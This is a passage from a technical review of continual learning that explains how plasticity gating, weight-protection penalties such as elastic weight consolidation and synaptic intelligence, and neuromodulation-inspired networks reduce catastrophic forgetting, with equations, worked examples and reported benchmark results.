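### Gates since 2025

The scores above come from an earlier period, when most tests used digit images with shuffled pixels and supplied a task label. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024), a review from the end of that period, concludes that activity gating alone cannot compete with stabilization but that the two work well together. It adds that nobody yet knows whether the brain uses a similar combination.

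More recent work focuses more on where the context comes from. *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse* (2025) pairs a recurrent network with a separate model of the tasks, whose output determines how the recurrent network behaves. The pair learned a series of tasks in several orders without the severe forgetting that ordinary training caused. Slowing changes to the important weights, which had helped Masse and colleagues, did not prevent forgetting here on its own. The evidence that recurrent networks need some form of context gating is therefore stronger than it was in 2018.

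*Context Channel Capacity* (2026) makes the dependence on context explicit by proposing a measure of how much information about the task reaches a network through its context signal. It links forgetting to the absence of this information. It also deliberately gives the network the wrong context, a simple check that would suit any gated network. A collapse in accuracy shows that the network relies on its context, while unchanged accuracy shows that the gate has no effect. The paper's own system still needs information about where one task ends and the next begins, and one of its ways of inferring the context needs the correct answers, much as the detector of Barry and colleagues does.

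A network that generated gates from its own activity would not need a task label. *Neuromodulation-inspired gated associative memory networks* (2025) describes such gates for recalling stored patterns, but does not apply them to learning one task after another. Researchers continue to develop gates for sequential learning, as in *Gated Target Propagation for Compositional Generalization in Continual Learning* (2026) and *Continual Learning of Dynamical Systems in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), which uses recyclable gates on units.

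A gate can also work without a context signal by opening only when the network makes a mistake, though a mistake does not by itself identify which weights should be left alone. *Mistake gating leads to energy and memory efficient continual learning* (2026) tests this kind of gate in an image network that had learned some categories and then had to learn more. The gate greatly reduced the number of weight updates, but accuracy on the old and new categories changed over training almost as it did without the gate. When every layer could change, the network lost accuracy on the old categories. Restricting learning to the later layers made the new categories much quicker to learn.

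Gradual change is still difficult for all methods that store a separate gate for each task. If a camera's pictures darken slowly over a year, there is no moment when one task ends, and *Context Channel Capacity* acknowledges that even the meaning of "context" is then unclear.

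## Protecting the weights that old tasks depend on

Random masks worked far better over a long series of tasks when the network also resisted changes to weights that earlier tasks relied on. This resistance is itself a form of plasticity gating. A weight's importance to earlier tasks determines how far its gate closes, regardless of the current context.

### A spring on every weight

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced elastic weight consolidation. They start from Bayes' rule. Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights, and let a network learn task A and then task B from independent sets of examples. The probability of the weights given both sets is

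$$\log p(\theta\,|\,A,B) = \log p(B\,|\,\theta) + \log p(\theta\,|\,A) - \log p(B)$$

The first term on the right is the loss on B with its sign reversed, and the last does not depend on the weights. All the information about A is therefore in the middle term, which measures how plausible each setting of the weights is after A. Nobody can compute it exactly for a deep network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a bell curve, centered on the weights $\theta_A$ that the network had after task A. The logarithm of a bell curve is a parabola, so training on B now means minimizing

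$$L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\Big[F_1\,(\theta_1-\theta_{A,1})^2 + F_2\,(\theta_2-\theta_{A,2})^2 + \cdots\Big]$$

This penalty has the same form as the energy of a spring that ties each weight to its old value. The spring's stiffness is $\lambda F_i$, where $\lambda$ sets how important the old task is and $F_i$, the Fisher information, measures how much the old task depends on weight $i$.

To find $F_i$ after training on A, a program takes each of A's examples and measures, for every possible answer, the slope of the logarithm of the network's probability for that answer with respect to the weight. It squares these slopes and averages them over the answers, weighted by their probabilities, and then over the examples. A large $F_i$ means that a small change in the weight would noticeably alter the network's answers. Near a minimum of the loss, $F_i$ also equals the curvature of the loss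 with respect to that weight.

When calculating a weight's importance, programmers often save time by adding up the slopes of a whole batch of examples before squaring the total. If one example has a slope of 1 and another a slope of −1, the sum is 0 and the weight looks useless, although both examples depend on it. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared the options on small photographs in five pairs of categories, with the pair given at test time. Accuracy was 84.9% with the exact calculation, 83.4% with the batch shortcut and 69.5% with no protection. The exact calculation on only 500 examples per task gave 84.6%, so using fewer examples is a better way to save time. Other measures of importance also work. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) reports slightly better results from running averages of squared gradients that the training program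 already keeps for another purpose.

In the earlier two-weight example, task A had the input (1, 0). If the loss is half the squared error, $F$ for each weight is the average square of its input, so it is 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second. The penalty therefore holds the first weight in place and lets the second move freely, and the network reaches (1, −3), the solution that preserves task A.

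The method works less well when the old task depends on a combination of weights. If A's input had been (0.6, 0.8), $F$ would be 0.36 and 0.64. A change along (0.8, −0.6) does not harm A and a change along (0.6, 0.8) harms it most, yet their penalties are almost the same (0.46 and 0.54, times $\lambda/2$). The full Fisher information is a table that also records how pairs of weights act together, but elastic weight consolidation keeps only its diagonal, one number per weight. This is why Hiratani found protecting directions more reliable.

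### How a penalty differs from a slower learning rate

Take a single weight that is at 0 after task A, and let the loss on task B be $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$, which is lowest at 1. The new task pulls with strength 1. If the spring has a stiffness of 9, the two forces balance where

$$1-\theta = 9\,\theta$$

so the weight settles at 0.1, a tenth of the way to its new optimum. If 9 is also the true curvature of the loss on A, this is the best compromise. The two losses add up to 0.45, compared with 0.5 if the weight had stayed at 0 and 4.5 if it had gone all the way to 1.

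A lower learning rate delays forgetting but doesn't prevent it. Without a spring, at a learning rate of 0.01, the weight reaches 0.993 after 500 steps. At a rate of 0.001, it reaches 0.39 after 500 steps and 0.993 after 5,000. With the spring, it stays at 0.1 however long training continues.

The two methods behave more alike when the new task can use other weights. Suppose the output is the sum of two weights and has to rise by 1. If the first weight has a ninth of the second's learning rate, the first rises by 0.1 and the second by 0.9, and learning stops because the output is right. Weak springs on the two weights, with the first nine times as stiff as the second, produce almost the same changes.

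A neuromodulator that gates plasticity by multiplying an eligibility trace acts on the learning rate. It can steer learning toward other synapses, but if it lets some learning through at a protected synapse and new experience keeps changing that synapse, the old strength is eventually lost. A spring-like force can pull the synapse back toward its old strength, but only if the synapse keeps some record of that strength. Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that their method needs three numbers per synapse, and speculate that short-lived and long-lasting forms of plasticity might hold them.

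### What the springs achieved

A network trained in the ordinary way on digits with shuffled pixels forgot the first task after learning the second. Penalizing changes to all weights equally protected the first task fairly well but left too little freedom to learn the second. When the penalty on each weight depended on its importance to the first task, the network learned both. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also compared which weights mattered to each task. When two tasks differed only in a small square of pixels, the network used similar weights for both in every layer. When most of the picture was shuffled, it used different weights in the early layers but still shared those near the output.

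A harder test used ten Atari games, which the network practiced in long blocks, returning to some of them later. Each game was worth at most 1 point, earned by playing at human level or better. Without elastic weight consolidation, which resists changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks, the total score stayed below 1 out of 10. With it, the network learned to play several games, though it did not match ten separate networks. The network also had help from a few weights specific to each game, a separate store of recent experience for each, and a module that inferred the current game from the screen.

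The researchers also tested whether $F$ measured importance correctly by adding noise to the weights of a network that had learned one game. Noise that mostly spared the important weights did less harm than the same noise applied everywhere. But noise confined to weights that $F$ rated as irrelevant did just as much harm as noise that mostly spared the important ones, when it should have done none. $F$ therefore rates some weights as irrelevant when they do affect performance.

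### Measuring importance during training

Elastic weight consolidation needs an extra pass through the data after each task. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, showed that each weight can keep its own account during training. When the weights change by small amounts $\delta_k$, the loss changes by about the sum of $g_k\delta_k$, where $g_k$ is the slope for weight $k$. The program adds up each weight's share of the improvement and, at the end of the task, divides by the square of the distance $\Delta_k$ that the weight moved:

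$$\omega_k = -\sum_t g_k(t)\,\delta_k(t) \qquad\qquad \Omega_k = \frac{\omega_k}{\Delta_k^2+\xi}$$

The small number $\xi$ prevents division by zero. With more than two tasks, the values of $\Omega_k$ from the earlier tasks add up. The penalty on each weight is $c\,\Omega_k$ times the squared distance from its old value, where $c$ plays the role of $\lambda$.

Dividing the fall in loss by the squared distance the weight moved gives a measure of curvature. If a weight moves from 0 to 2 and the loss is $\tfrac32(\theta-2)^2$, the loss falls by 6. Dividing by 2² gives 1.5, so with $c=1$ the penalty is $1.5\,(\theta-2)^2$, which equals the original loss. In real training, noisy gradients inflate $\omega_k$, so $c$ usually has to be smaller than 1.

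Synaptic intelligence did about as well as elastic weight consolidation on ten shuffled-digit tasks. In another test, a network learned ten categories of photographs and then five more sets of ten. On the later sets, the network matched or beat networks trained on one set alone, so protecting the old weights did not prevent transfer.

Neither method needs to know the current task to protect a weight, but both need a signal that a task has ended, because that is when they record the old values and update the importance. *Free-Energy-Gated Plasticity for Real-Time Online Motor Learning in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) had to alter synaptic intelligence to compare it with a robot's own learning rule, because the robot's lessons had no boundaries. The altered version updates importance at every step and ties all the weights to their starting values, so it also works against what the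 robot has learned since.

### Blocking a weight only if both its ends mattered

Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, combine a gate on plasticity with a learned mask for each task. Every unit has an adjustable number for every task, and a steep function turns it into a gate value that ends up close to 0 or 1. After each task, the program records the highest gate value $a_i$ that each unit has had so far. When the next task begins, it multiplies the gradient of the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$ by

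$$1-\min(a_i,\,a_j)$$

If both units that a weight connects mattered fully to an old task, the weight is frozen. If one had a mask value of 1 and the other 0.2, the weight learns at 80% of the normal rate. If either unit was off in every old task, the weight can change freely without affecting those tasks, because a sending unit that is off passes nothing through the weight and a receiving unit that is off passes nothing on. This protection works only if the old task's masks are restored at recall, so the method needs the task label then as well.

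A penalty on switching on new units encourages the network to use fewer of them for each task, which leaves more free for other tasks. The network can reuse units from old tasks without this penalty.

Serrà and colleagues trained networks on eight image datasets in random order. They scored forgetting on a scale where 0 means a network performs as well as one trained on all the tasks together and −1 means it performs no better than guessing. Hard attention scored −0.06, elastic weight consolidation −0.25 and ordinary training −0.66.

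### Synapses with a history

The biological counterpart of these methods is metaplasticity, in which a synapse's history alters how readily it changes. Kirkpatrick and colleagues cite experiments in which mice that learned a new skill developed enlarged dendritic spines. Many of these spines persisted for months while the mice learned other things, and when researchers selectively shrank them, the skill disappeared. These experiments are strong evidence that the memory depends on stable synapses, but they do not establish whether synapses become stable because a task depends on them.

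Theory gives a reason to expect more than a single number at each synapse. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* describes a simple case in which each of $N$ synapses is either weak or strong and each new memory flips it with probability $q$. Even an observer who could inspect every synapse would lose track of a memory after about

$$\frac{\ln(q\sqrt{N})}{q}$$

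further memories. With $q=0.1$ and 10,000 synapses, that is 23 memories. A million synapses give only 46. Making $q$ smaller extends the lifetime but leaves a fainter trace to begin with.

The cascade model of Fusi and colleagues (2005) gives each synapse two strengths, weak and strong, and a series of hidden states at each strength. When a strong synapse receives another signal to strengthen, its strength stays the same but it moves to a deeper state, where it is less likely to weaken later. Some synapses therefore change easily and store new memories, while others hold old ones. As a result, forgetting follows a power law over a long period instead of an exponential decay. A later model by Benna and Fusi replaces the hidden states with a chain of linked variables, like beakers joined by pipes, and preserves memories for longer.

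These results assume that memories are unrelated and that strengthening and weakening balance out, neither of which holds in a deep network trained by gradient descent. According to the review, direct use of the cascade model in such networks had met with limited success by 2024. One promising case is a network whose weights can only be +1 or −1. During training, each weight has a hidden number whose sign sets its value. A weight with a hidden number of 3 is much harder to flip than one with a hidden number of 0.1, though both weights are +1. Laborieux and colleagues strengthened this effect by shrinking any update that would move a large hidden number toward zero. On six shuffled-digit tasks, their network did as well as one with elastic weight consolidation, without a signal that a task had ended.

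Synaptic intelligence is easier to imagine in a brain than the Fisher information. Under plain gradient descent, $\omega_k$ is proportional to the sum of a synapse's squared changes, which the synapse could in principle track itself, though Zenke and colleagues do not claim that real synapses do so.

### Where protection fails

Synaptic intelligence does little better than elastic weight consolidation in class-incremental tests. On the digits it reached 21.2%, barely above plain sequential training. The next table shows the final accuracy, in percent, that van de Ven and colleagues reported on a harder set, 100 categories of small photographs split into ten groups of ten.

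| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 74.8 | 22.6 | 8.1 |
| Replay of 100 stored examples per class | 76.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| Separate generative model for each class | not tested | not tested | 46.8 |
| All groups together | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

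As on the digits, both methods come close to joint training only when the network is told which group a picture belongs to. The generative models do much better in the class-incremental setting, without replaying old examples. Each one learns what a single category looks like, and the program picks the category whose model fits the new picture best, so it needs no context signal. Learning a new category leaves the older models unchanged. The generative models used up to three times as many weights as the other methods, and on these photographs they worked on features from frozen, pretrained layers.

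### Running out of room

Each protected task leaves the weights less free to change for the next. In the one-weight case, nine earlier tasks of strength 1 add up to a stiffness of 9, so the tenth task can move the weight only a tenth of the way to its own optimum, and the fiftieth only a fiftieth. Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues (2026) derive the same decline in *NORACL* for elastic weight consolidation in a network of fixed size that learns random associations. The share of new information the network stores falls in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of tasks so far.

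Network size can matter a great deal. On ten shuffled-digit tasks without task labels at test time, networks with one hidden layer and elastic weight consolidation averaged 44.0% accuracy with 12,700 weights, 60.3% with twice as many and 76.0% with four times as many. When the tasks shared most of their structure, as with pairs of digits sorted into two classes, extra size made little difference.

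Raghunathan and colleagues therefore let the network grow. It adds units to a layer when the existing units all respond differently from one another and their weights are already important. The new units start with outgoing weights of zero, so adding them doesn't change the network's answers. On the shuffled digits, the growing network reached 79.9% with about 47,600 weights. Over 50 tasks, it declined more slowly than fixed networks of similar final size, but it still ended at about 48%.

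Hard attention runs out of room more abruptly, because a frozen weight can never change again. *AdaHAT* (Wang, Bo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the all-or-nothing freeze by multiplying each weight's update by $r/(m+r)$. Here $m$ is the smaller of two counts, the number of earlier tasks that used each of the units the weight connects, and $r$ grows as unused units become scarce. For a weight with $m=3$, the multiplier is 0.003 when $r$ is 0.01 and 0.25 when $r$ is 1. The network protects old tasks almost completely while it has room, then loosens protection first on the weights that the fewest tasks use. Average accuracy was higher than with hard attention, especially over long sequences of tasks, but there was some forgetting.

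### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also get worse at learning new tasks when nothing protects its old weights. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* by training a network on thousands of tasks in sequence. Each task was to tell apart two categories of photographs, such as cats and houses. They measured accuracy only on the current task, so forgetting earlier tasks could not affect the result. Accuracy was as high as 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task the network did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network with no hidden layers.

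Another experiment ruled out forgetting by keeping all the old examples in the training set. A network started with five categories of photographs and received five more at a time until it had 100. At first it did better than a network retrained from scratch at each stage, but by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. In a third experiment, a simulated ant learned to walk. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, although nothing in its surroundings had changed.

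In these networks, the weights kept growing, the units became more alike, and many units became inactive for nearly every input. A permanently inactive unit is like one whose activity gate never reopens, so it cannot recover.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a few little-used units during training. A unit's usefulness is a running average of its activity multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. The algorithm gives the least useful unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, then doesn't reset it again for a while so it has time to learn. In the test with 100 categories, this replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates, and the loss of plasticity disappeared. A penalty that pulls all the weights toward zero also helped in many cases.

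Both remedies can make a network forget old tasks. The running average keeps 99% of its value at each update, so a unit that becomes inactive when the task changes has less than 1% of its former score after 500 updates. It may then be among the first replaced, even if an old task depends on it. The pull toward zero also shrinks weights that the current task does not use, whereas elastic weight consolidation pulls them back toward their old values. Dohare and colleagues' tests could not reveal this harm, because they either did not measure performance on old tasks or kept training the network on them. A learner that must also remember old tasks would have to judge each unit's usefulness over its whole history, which would leave it fewer units to replace as tasks accumulate.

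## Networks with a learned or broadcast plasticity signal

Elastic weight consolidation and related methods protect a weight according to its importance to earlier tasks. Neuromodulators in a brain respond to current events such as a reward or a surprise, and several groups have built networks with a comparable signal. In some, the designers fixed by hand where the signal goes. In others, an evolutionary algorithm or gradient descent shaped the signal before testing.

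### Chemicals that spread from two points

In *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple neural networks*, Velez and Clune (2017) placed a network's 33 units on a flat map and let simulated chemicals spread across it. The network controls a forager that meets eight kinds of food, each described by three numbers that are 1 or −1. In each season, one of the three numbers shows whether a food is nutritious. For example, a 1 in the first position might mean nutritious in summer, and a −1 in the second might mean nutritious in winter. Each season lasts five days, and the forager sees every food each day. A lifetime lasts three years, each with one summer and one winter, and the rule for each season stays the same throughout.

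The weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$ changes by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\, m_i\, a_i\, a_j$$

where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activities of the two units and $m_i$ is the chemical signal at unit $i$. This is a three-factor rule without the eligibility trace. One source sits at the left of the map and releases chemical only in summer. The other sits at the right and releases it only in winter. A source's output is 1 after the forager eats something nutritious, −1 after it eats poison, and 0 if it did not eat. The signal therefore sets the sign of learning as well as its location. It weakens with distance, from 0.94 for a unit right at the source to 0.23 at one unit of distance and 0.02 at 1.5, beyond which it is zero. The sources are six units apart, so no unit receives both.

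Velez and Clune used an evolutionary algorithm to set each network's wiring and starting weights, breeding 400 networks for 20,000 generations, and repeated this 50 times. For comparison, they evolved networks with ordinary neuromodulation, in which special units send the signal $m_i$ through connections that must evolve. Both kinds of network received the same feedback about food.

They then tested the best network from each run in 80 new lifetimes and counted the seasons after which it knew both sets of rules. The best possible score is about 400, because no network can know the winter rules after its first summer. The median for networks with diffusion was 395, or 381 if evolution also penalized connections. The median for ordinary neuromodulation was 84. The summer and winter rules were identical in 14 of the 80 lifetimes, and 14 lifetimes of six seasons make 84 seasons. So these networks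 almost never held two different sets of rules at once.

In networks with diffusion, learning in summer changed the weights used in summer, and learning in winter changed a different set. Most of the successful networks contained two separate paths from input to output. A few networks without diffusion also evolved separate paths, and they too forgot little. This suggests that separate paths protect the old rules and that diffusion is one way to produce them.

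The designers supplied much of this separation themselves by choosing the number of sources, their positions and which season's feedback each one carried. They also gave the network a separate output for each season and read only the current season's output, which amounts to a task label at recall. When they let evolution place the sources, it struggled, either wiring irrelevant signals into them or putting them so close together that learning was no longer local. The experiment shows that a correctly targeted plasticity gate prevents forgetting in a tiny network, but it leaves open how a network would come to target the gate correctly.

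It also does not compare networks with and without a gate. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, had tried that comparison on an earlier version of the task, but the networks without neuromodulation learned too little for a measure of forgetting to be meaningful.

### A network that scales its own changes

Evolution works by trial and error and has mostly produced small networks. Miconi, Rawal and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropamine*, made the plasticity signal something that gradient descent can train. Each connection has a fixed part $w_{ij}$ and a changeable part $H_{ij}$ that starts at zero in every episode:

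$$x_j(t) = \tanh\Big(\sum_i \big(w_{ij} + \alpha_{ij} H_{ij}(t)\big)\, x_i(t-1)\Big)$$

$$H_{ij}(t+1) = H_{ij}(t) + M(t)\, x_i(t-1)\, x_j(t)$$

Here $x$ stands for the units' activities, $\alpha_{ij}$ sets how plastic a connection can be, and a limit keeps $H_{ij}$ between −1 and 1. The signal $M(t)$ is one of the network's outputs, computed from its current input and memory, including the last reward. Between episodes, gradient descent adjusts $w$, $\alpha$ and the weights that produce $M$.

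Suppose a connection has $w = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 2$, and the two units have activities of 0.8 and 0.5. If $M$ is 0.5, $H$ rises from 0 to 0.2 and the connection's effective strength goes from 0.5 to 0.9. If $M$ is −0.5, the strength falls to 0.1. If $M$ is 0, the strength stays at 0.5 and the signal still passes, so $M$ gates only the connection's plasticity.

In a second version, $M$ multiplies a decaying eligibility trace, as dopamine seems to do in the striatum.

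In one test, the network received pairs of patterns and had to report whether a target pattern was among them. Only the reward revealed which of four patterns was the target, and all four were new in every episode. Networks with the signal learned the task. Networks with plastic connections but no signal failed, as did networks without plastic connections. In a maze with a hidden reward, networks with the signal again did better than those with plasticity alone.

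The largest test was predicting the next word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with about 929,000 training words. The score is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses among, so lower is better.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Small recurrent network, 4.8 million weights | 104.26 |
| The same with plastic connections | 103.80 |
| The same with plastic connections and the signal | 102.65 |
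| The same with the signal acting on an eligibility trace | 102.48 |
| Large recurrent network, 24.2 million weights | 62.48 |
| The same with plastic connections and the signal | 61.44 |

Miconi and colleagues' controls are among the cleanest for any network in this family. They shrank the plastic networks to offset the extra parameters and tuned all four small models equally hard. Adding plasticity improved perplexity by 0.46, and adding the signal with the trace improved it by another 1.32, so the signal accounts for about three-quarters of the gain. The total gain is under 2%, and the difference between the two versions of the signal could be chance (p = 0.066).

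None of these tests measures forgetting. In the two reward tasks, the changeable part of each connection resets to zero at the start of each episode, and the weights that hold lasting knowledge do not change during the episode. The signal is also poorly suited to keeping tasks apart. In the reward tasks, every plastic connection receives the same number $M$, so the signal has the same limits as a broadcast neuromodulator. In the language models, each connection or unit multiplies $M$ by its own factor, but those factors stay fixed after training, so the signal still can't move learning from one group of connections to another.

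A separate network can supply a more detailed signal. Schmidgall and Hays (2022), in *Learning to Learn Online with Neuromodulated Synaptic Plasticity in Spiking Neural Networks*, trained two spiking networks together. One has 48 hidden neurons and plastic synapses. The other has two layers of 64 neurons, receives the same input along with the first network's activity, and sends the first network different signals for strengthening and weakening, specific to each input neuron. In their task, a simulated rodent runs down a corridor counting cues on the left and right, then turns toward the side with more. Before each problem, the program shuffles which of 20 sensory neurons carries which cue, and the rodent has to learn the new arrangement from one example of each answer. They call the problem one-shot continual learning, but each test covers only the arrangement the network has just practiced,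 so it measures quick learning more than retention.

### A second network that masks the first

Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Continually Learn*, trained a gate directly for the ability to learn without forgetting. Their system, ANML, has two networks of about the same size that receive the same image. The prediction network classifies the image. The neuromodulatory network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each unit in the prediction network's last hidden layer, and each unit's activity is multiplied by its number.

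This gate scales a unit's activity, so it affects the weights indirectly. A gate of 0.1 cuts both the changes in the unit's outgoing weights and their contribution to the output to a tenth. If two pictures both have a gate of 0.1 on a unit, learning one disturbs the other through that unit only a hundredth as much as it would without gates.

Beaulieu and colleagues gated activity because, they argue, gating learning alone would leave two skills intact in their own parts of the network but still let both drive the output at once, so a system might try to ride a bicycle while playing chess. They also built a version that gated every synapse, which was competitive but needed too many weights.

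The pictures came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 examples of each. Training used 963 of the characters and had two nested loops. In the inner loop, a copy of the prediction network took 20 gradient steps, one for each example of a single character. The outer loop measured the copy's errors on that character and on 64 pictures drawn at random from all the training characters. It traced these errors back through the 20 steps and adjusted the starting weights of both networks so that the next round of learning would cause less forgetting. This process, called meta-training, ran for 20,000 rounds.

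During the test, only the last layer of the prediction network could change. The network learned 600 new characters in sequence, seeing 15 examples of each character once. At recall, it had no information about where one character ended and the next began, and it had to choose among all the characters it had learned. This is the class-incremental setting, where random masks cannot be used. Random guessing would score 0.17%.

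The main comparison was with online-aware meta-learning (OML), an earlier method with the same meta-training goal and about the same total number of weights, but no gating network. In the original version of OML, two layers learn during the test, and in a variant only one does. The table gives percentage accuracy on unseen examples of the 600 characters when the training examples arrive one character at a time and when they are shuffled. The shuffled scores for OML are calculated from the relative losses that Beaulieu and colleagues report.

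| Network | One character at a time | Shuffled | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANML | 63.8 | 71 | 10 |
| OML, two layers learning | 18.2 | about 61 | 70 |
| OML, one layer learning | 44.2 | about 61 | 27 |

ANML forgot much less, but it also scored about ten points higher when there was nothing to forget. Resistance to forgetting therefore accounts for roughly half of its 20-point lead over the better version of OML.

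In one control, an ordinary network trained on the same number of pictures from the 963 characters scored 99% lower when the new characters came in sequence than when they were shuffled, so exposure to similar pictures does not by itself prevent forgetting. OML's results show how much meta-training contributes without a gate. The total number of weights was about the same, so size does not explain the difference.

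However, the gate is not the only remaining difference between ANML and OML. ANML has two shallow networks side by side, while OML has one deep network. ANML also uses a normalization step, which was left out of OML because it made OML worse. All of ANML's prediction network learned in the inner loop, compared with only the last two layers of OML. No control meta-trained ANML again with the gating network removed and its weights put to another use.

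The system also depends on freezing part of the prediction network during the test. When the whole network could learn, accuracy fell from 63.8% to 31.5%. OML's accuracy dropped below 1% when its earlier layers could learn. The gate seems to make a network less prone to forgetting, but much of the protection comes from the frozen features.

The gate's outputs carry information about the pictures. Using the gate values alone, Beaulieu and colleagues gave each new picture the most common label among the five training pictures with the nearest values. This was right 70.9% of the time, compared with 24.3% for a gating network with random weights. The same test on the prediction network's activity was right 57% of the time before gating and 81.1% after. Gating also cut the share of active units from 53% to 5.9%. If each picture activated units at random, two pictures would share about 28% of all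 units before gating and about 0.35% after. OML's activity was even sparser, at 3.9%, but it forgot more, so sparsity alone cannot explain why the gated network forgot less.

A stricter test would feed the trained gate the wrong images, which would keep its average strength but remove its match to the input being learned. Another would apply the gate only to the weight changes and leave the network's activations alone, which would show whether gating plasticity itself helps or the system just produces better features.

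Later work has mostly moved away from the computationally demanding preparation. *Meta Continual Learning via Dynamic Programming* (2020) re-implemented both OML and ANML so that the gating network had to learn as the tasks arrived, without prior training. Beaulieu and colleagues noted that all their test characters came from the same collection as the training characters, and that they had not tried other kinds of tasks. A gate that must first train on hundreds of related tasks solves a narrower problem than a learner that starts without any training.

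### Surprise that opens one module

A network can avoid both hand-placed sources and meta-training if its own errors determine the target. *Fast adaptation to rule switching using neuronal surprise* (Barry and Gerstner, 2024) does this with a spiking network called SpikeSuM. The network receives a sequence of images in which only a few images can follow any given one, as when a camera moves between the rooms of an apartment. The rule is the layout of the apartment, which changes now and then without warning while the images stay the same.

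One group of neurons receives excitation from the prediction and inhibition from the actual image, and another group receives the reverse. When the prediction is right, the two inputs cancel and both groups are nearly quiet, but they fire when it is wrong. Their total activity measures surprise and drives a neuromodulatory signal that multiplies the changes at the plastic synapses. A surprising image can rewrite the network's predictions within the 100 milliseconds for which it appears.

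With one memory, surprise makes forgetting faster. The network quickly learns each new layout by erasing the last. This version, tested on layouts that never returned, beat the same network with a constant learning rate and came close to two statistical algorithms designed to detect such changes. (Its surprise signal also rose and fell with the surprise that 85 volunteers reported on a slider, with correlations of 0.76 when the rule changed and 0.84 when it did not.)

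SpikeSuM-C adds several copies of the memory, called modules, and a circuit in which they compete. Every module predicts the next image, and the one with the least activity, and so the best prediction, wins. The circuit blocks the neuromodulatory signal to all the others, so their synapses do not change even though their prediction neurons keep firing. This is plasticity gating in the strict sense, and the context signal comes from the modules' own errors instead of a label.

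The competition between modules can identify a layout quickly. Suppose there are 16 images and each can be followed by four of the other 15. If two layouts are unrelated, a step allowed in the new one has a 4 in 15 chance of being allowed in the old one, and the chance that three steps in a row are allowed is about 2%. A module for the old layout therefore soon makes errors, while a module that knows the new one is only uncertain about which of the four possible images comes next.

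Barry and Gerstner trained a network with five empty modules on a sequence that switched among four layouts. The network stored each layout in its own module, leaving the fifth empty. When a known layout returned, the network returned to that layout's module after a brief rise in error, while a single-module network had to learn the layout again. Surprise was also smaller for a returning layout than for a new one.

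SpikeSuM-C also changes how learning depends on surprise. In the single-module network, a bigger error always produces a bigger change. In SpikeSuM-C, small errors produce small corrections to the current memory, but very large errors leave it almost unchanged because another module has won the competition. The psychologist Samuel Gershman and colleagues had proposed a curve of this shape for human memory.

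When there are more layouts than modules, the modules relearn whatever layout is current, and forgetting returns. The switching is also sensitive to its settings, since those that suit four possible successors are unreliable with two, and vice versa. The main control is a single-module network, which has a fifth of the synapses. It shows that the modular system as a whole helps, but it doesn't separate the effect of competition from that of extra storage. A fair comparison would give a single network five times the synapses, or let all five modules learn at once. In the second case, they would probably all drift toward the current layout, which would make the gate essential to the benefit.

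### Levels of a modulator, and a controller for every unit

In *A brain-inspired algorithm that mitigates catastrophic forgetting*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) also make the signal depend on expectations. Their algorithm, neuromodulation-assisted credit assignment (NACA), uses an expectation signal to set the level of a simulated neuromodulator at selected synapses, which nonlinearly changes how much those synapses strengthen or weaken. NACA works in both spiking and ordinary networks. In five tests that introduced the classes to be recognized in stages, it forgot markedly less and required little computation.

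Zhang and colleagues mapped the weight changes and attribute the benefit to the changes being few and well targeted. If they are right, the targeting must matter more than the small number of changes, because Hiratani's random plasticity gate did not reduce forgetting. A control that changed the same number of randomly chosen synapses by the same amounts would settle the question.

Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues (2026), in *NeuMoSync*, went back to a learned controller but dropped the meta-training. The controller is a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. Its inputs are the current example and a short description of every unit in the main network, made up of the unit's position, a running average of its activity and some learned features. For each unit it outputs four numbers. Two of them mix the unit's current weights $\theta$ with a slow copy $\phi$:

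$$w = s\,\theta + c\,\phi \qquad\qquad \phi \leftarrow \beta\phi + (1-\beta)\theta$$

Another sets how the unit responds to negative totals, and the last adds a constant to its output. Ordinary backpropagation trains the controller and the main network together, with no task boundaries.

The number $s$ is partly a plasticity gate. By the chain rule, the slope for $\theta$ is $s$ times the slope for $w$, so under plain gradient descent the effective strength $w$ changes a quarter as much in a unit with $s = 0.5$ as in one with $s = 1$. A unit with $s = 0$ still works, using its slow copy, but the current example doesn't change its $\theta$. The slow copy delays forgetting but doesn't prevent it. With $\beta = 0.999$, it keeps 37% of an old value after 1,000 updates and less than 1% after 5,000.

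Razavi Rohani and colleagues tested the system on seven kinds of task sequence and a larger version of one of them. In several, the network repeatedly had to memorize new random labels for the same pictures. In others, it was given new classes of photographs or digits with shuffled pixels. They compared the system with about ten methods, including elastic weight consolidation and continual backpropagation, after searching for the best settings for each. The system kept its ability to learn better than the other methods did, with the largest gains on the random labels.

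These results concern loss of plasticity more than forgetting. The main score is average accuracy while the network is training on a task, which rewards fast learning. A second score, backward adaptation, measures how efficiently the network re-adapts to an old task. A network could score well on this measure after losing nearly all of the task, as the 1989 arithmetic network did.

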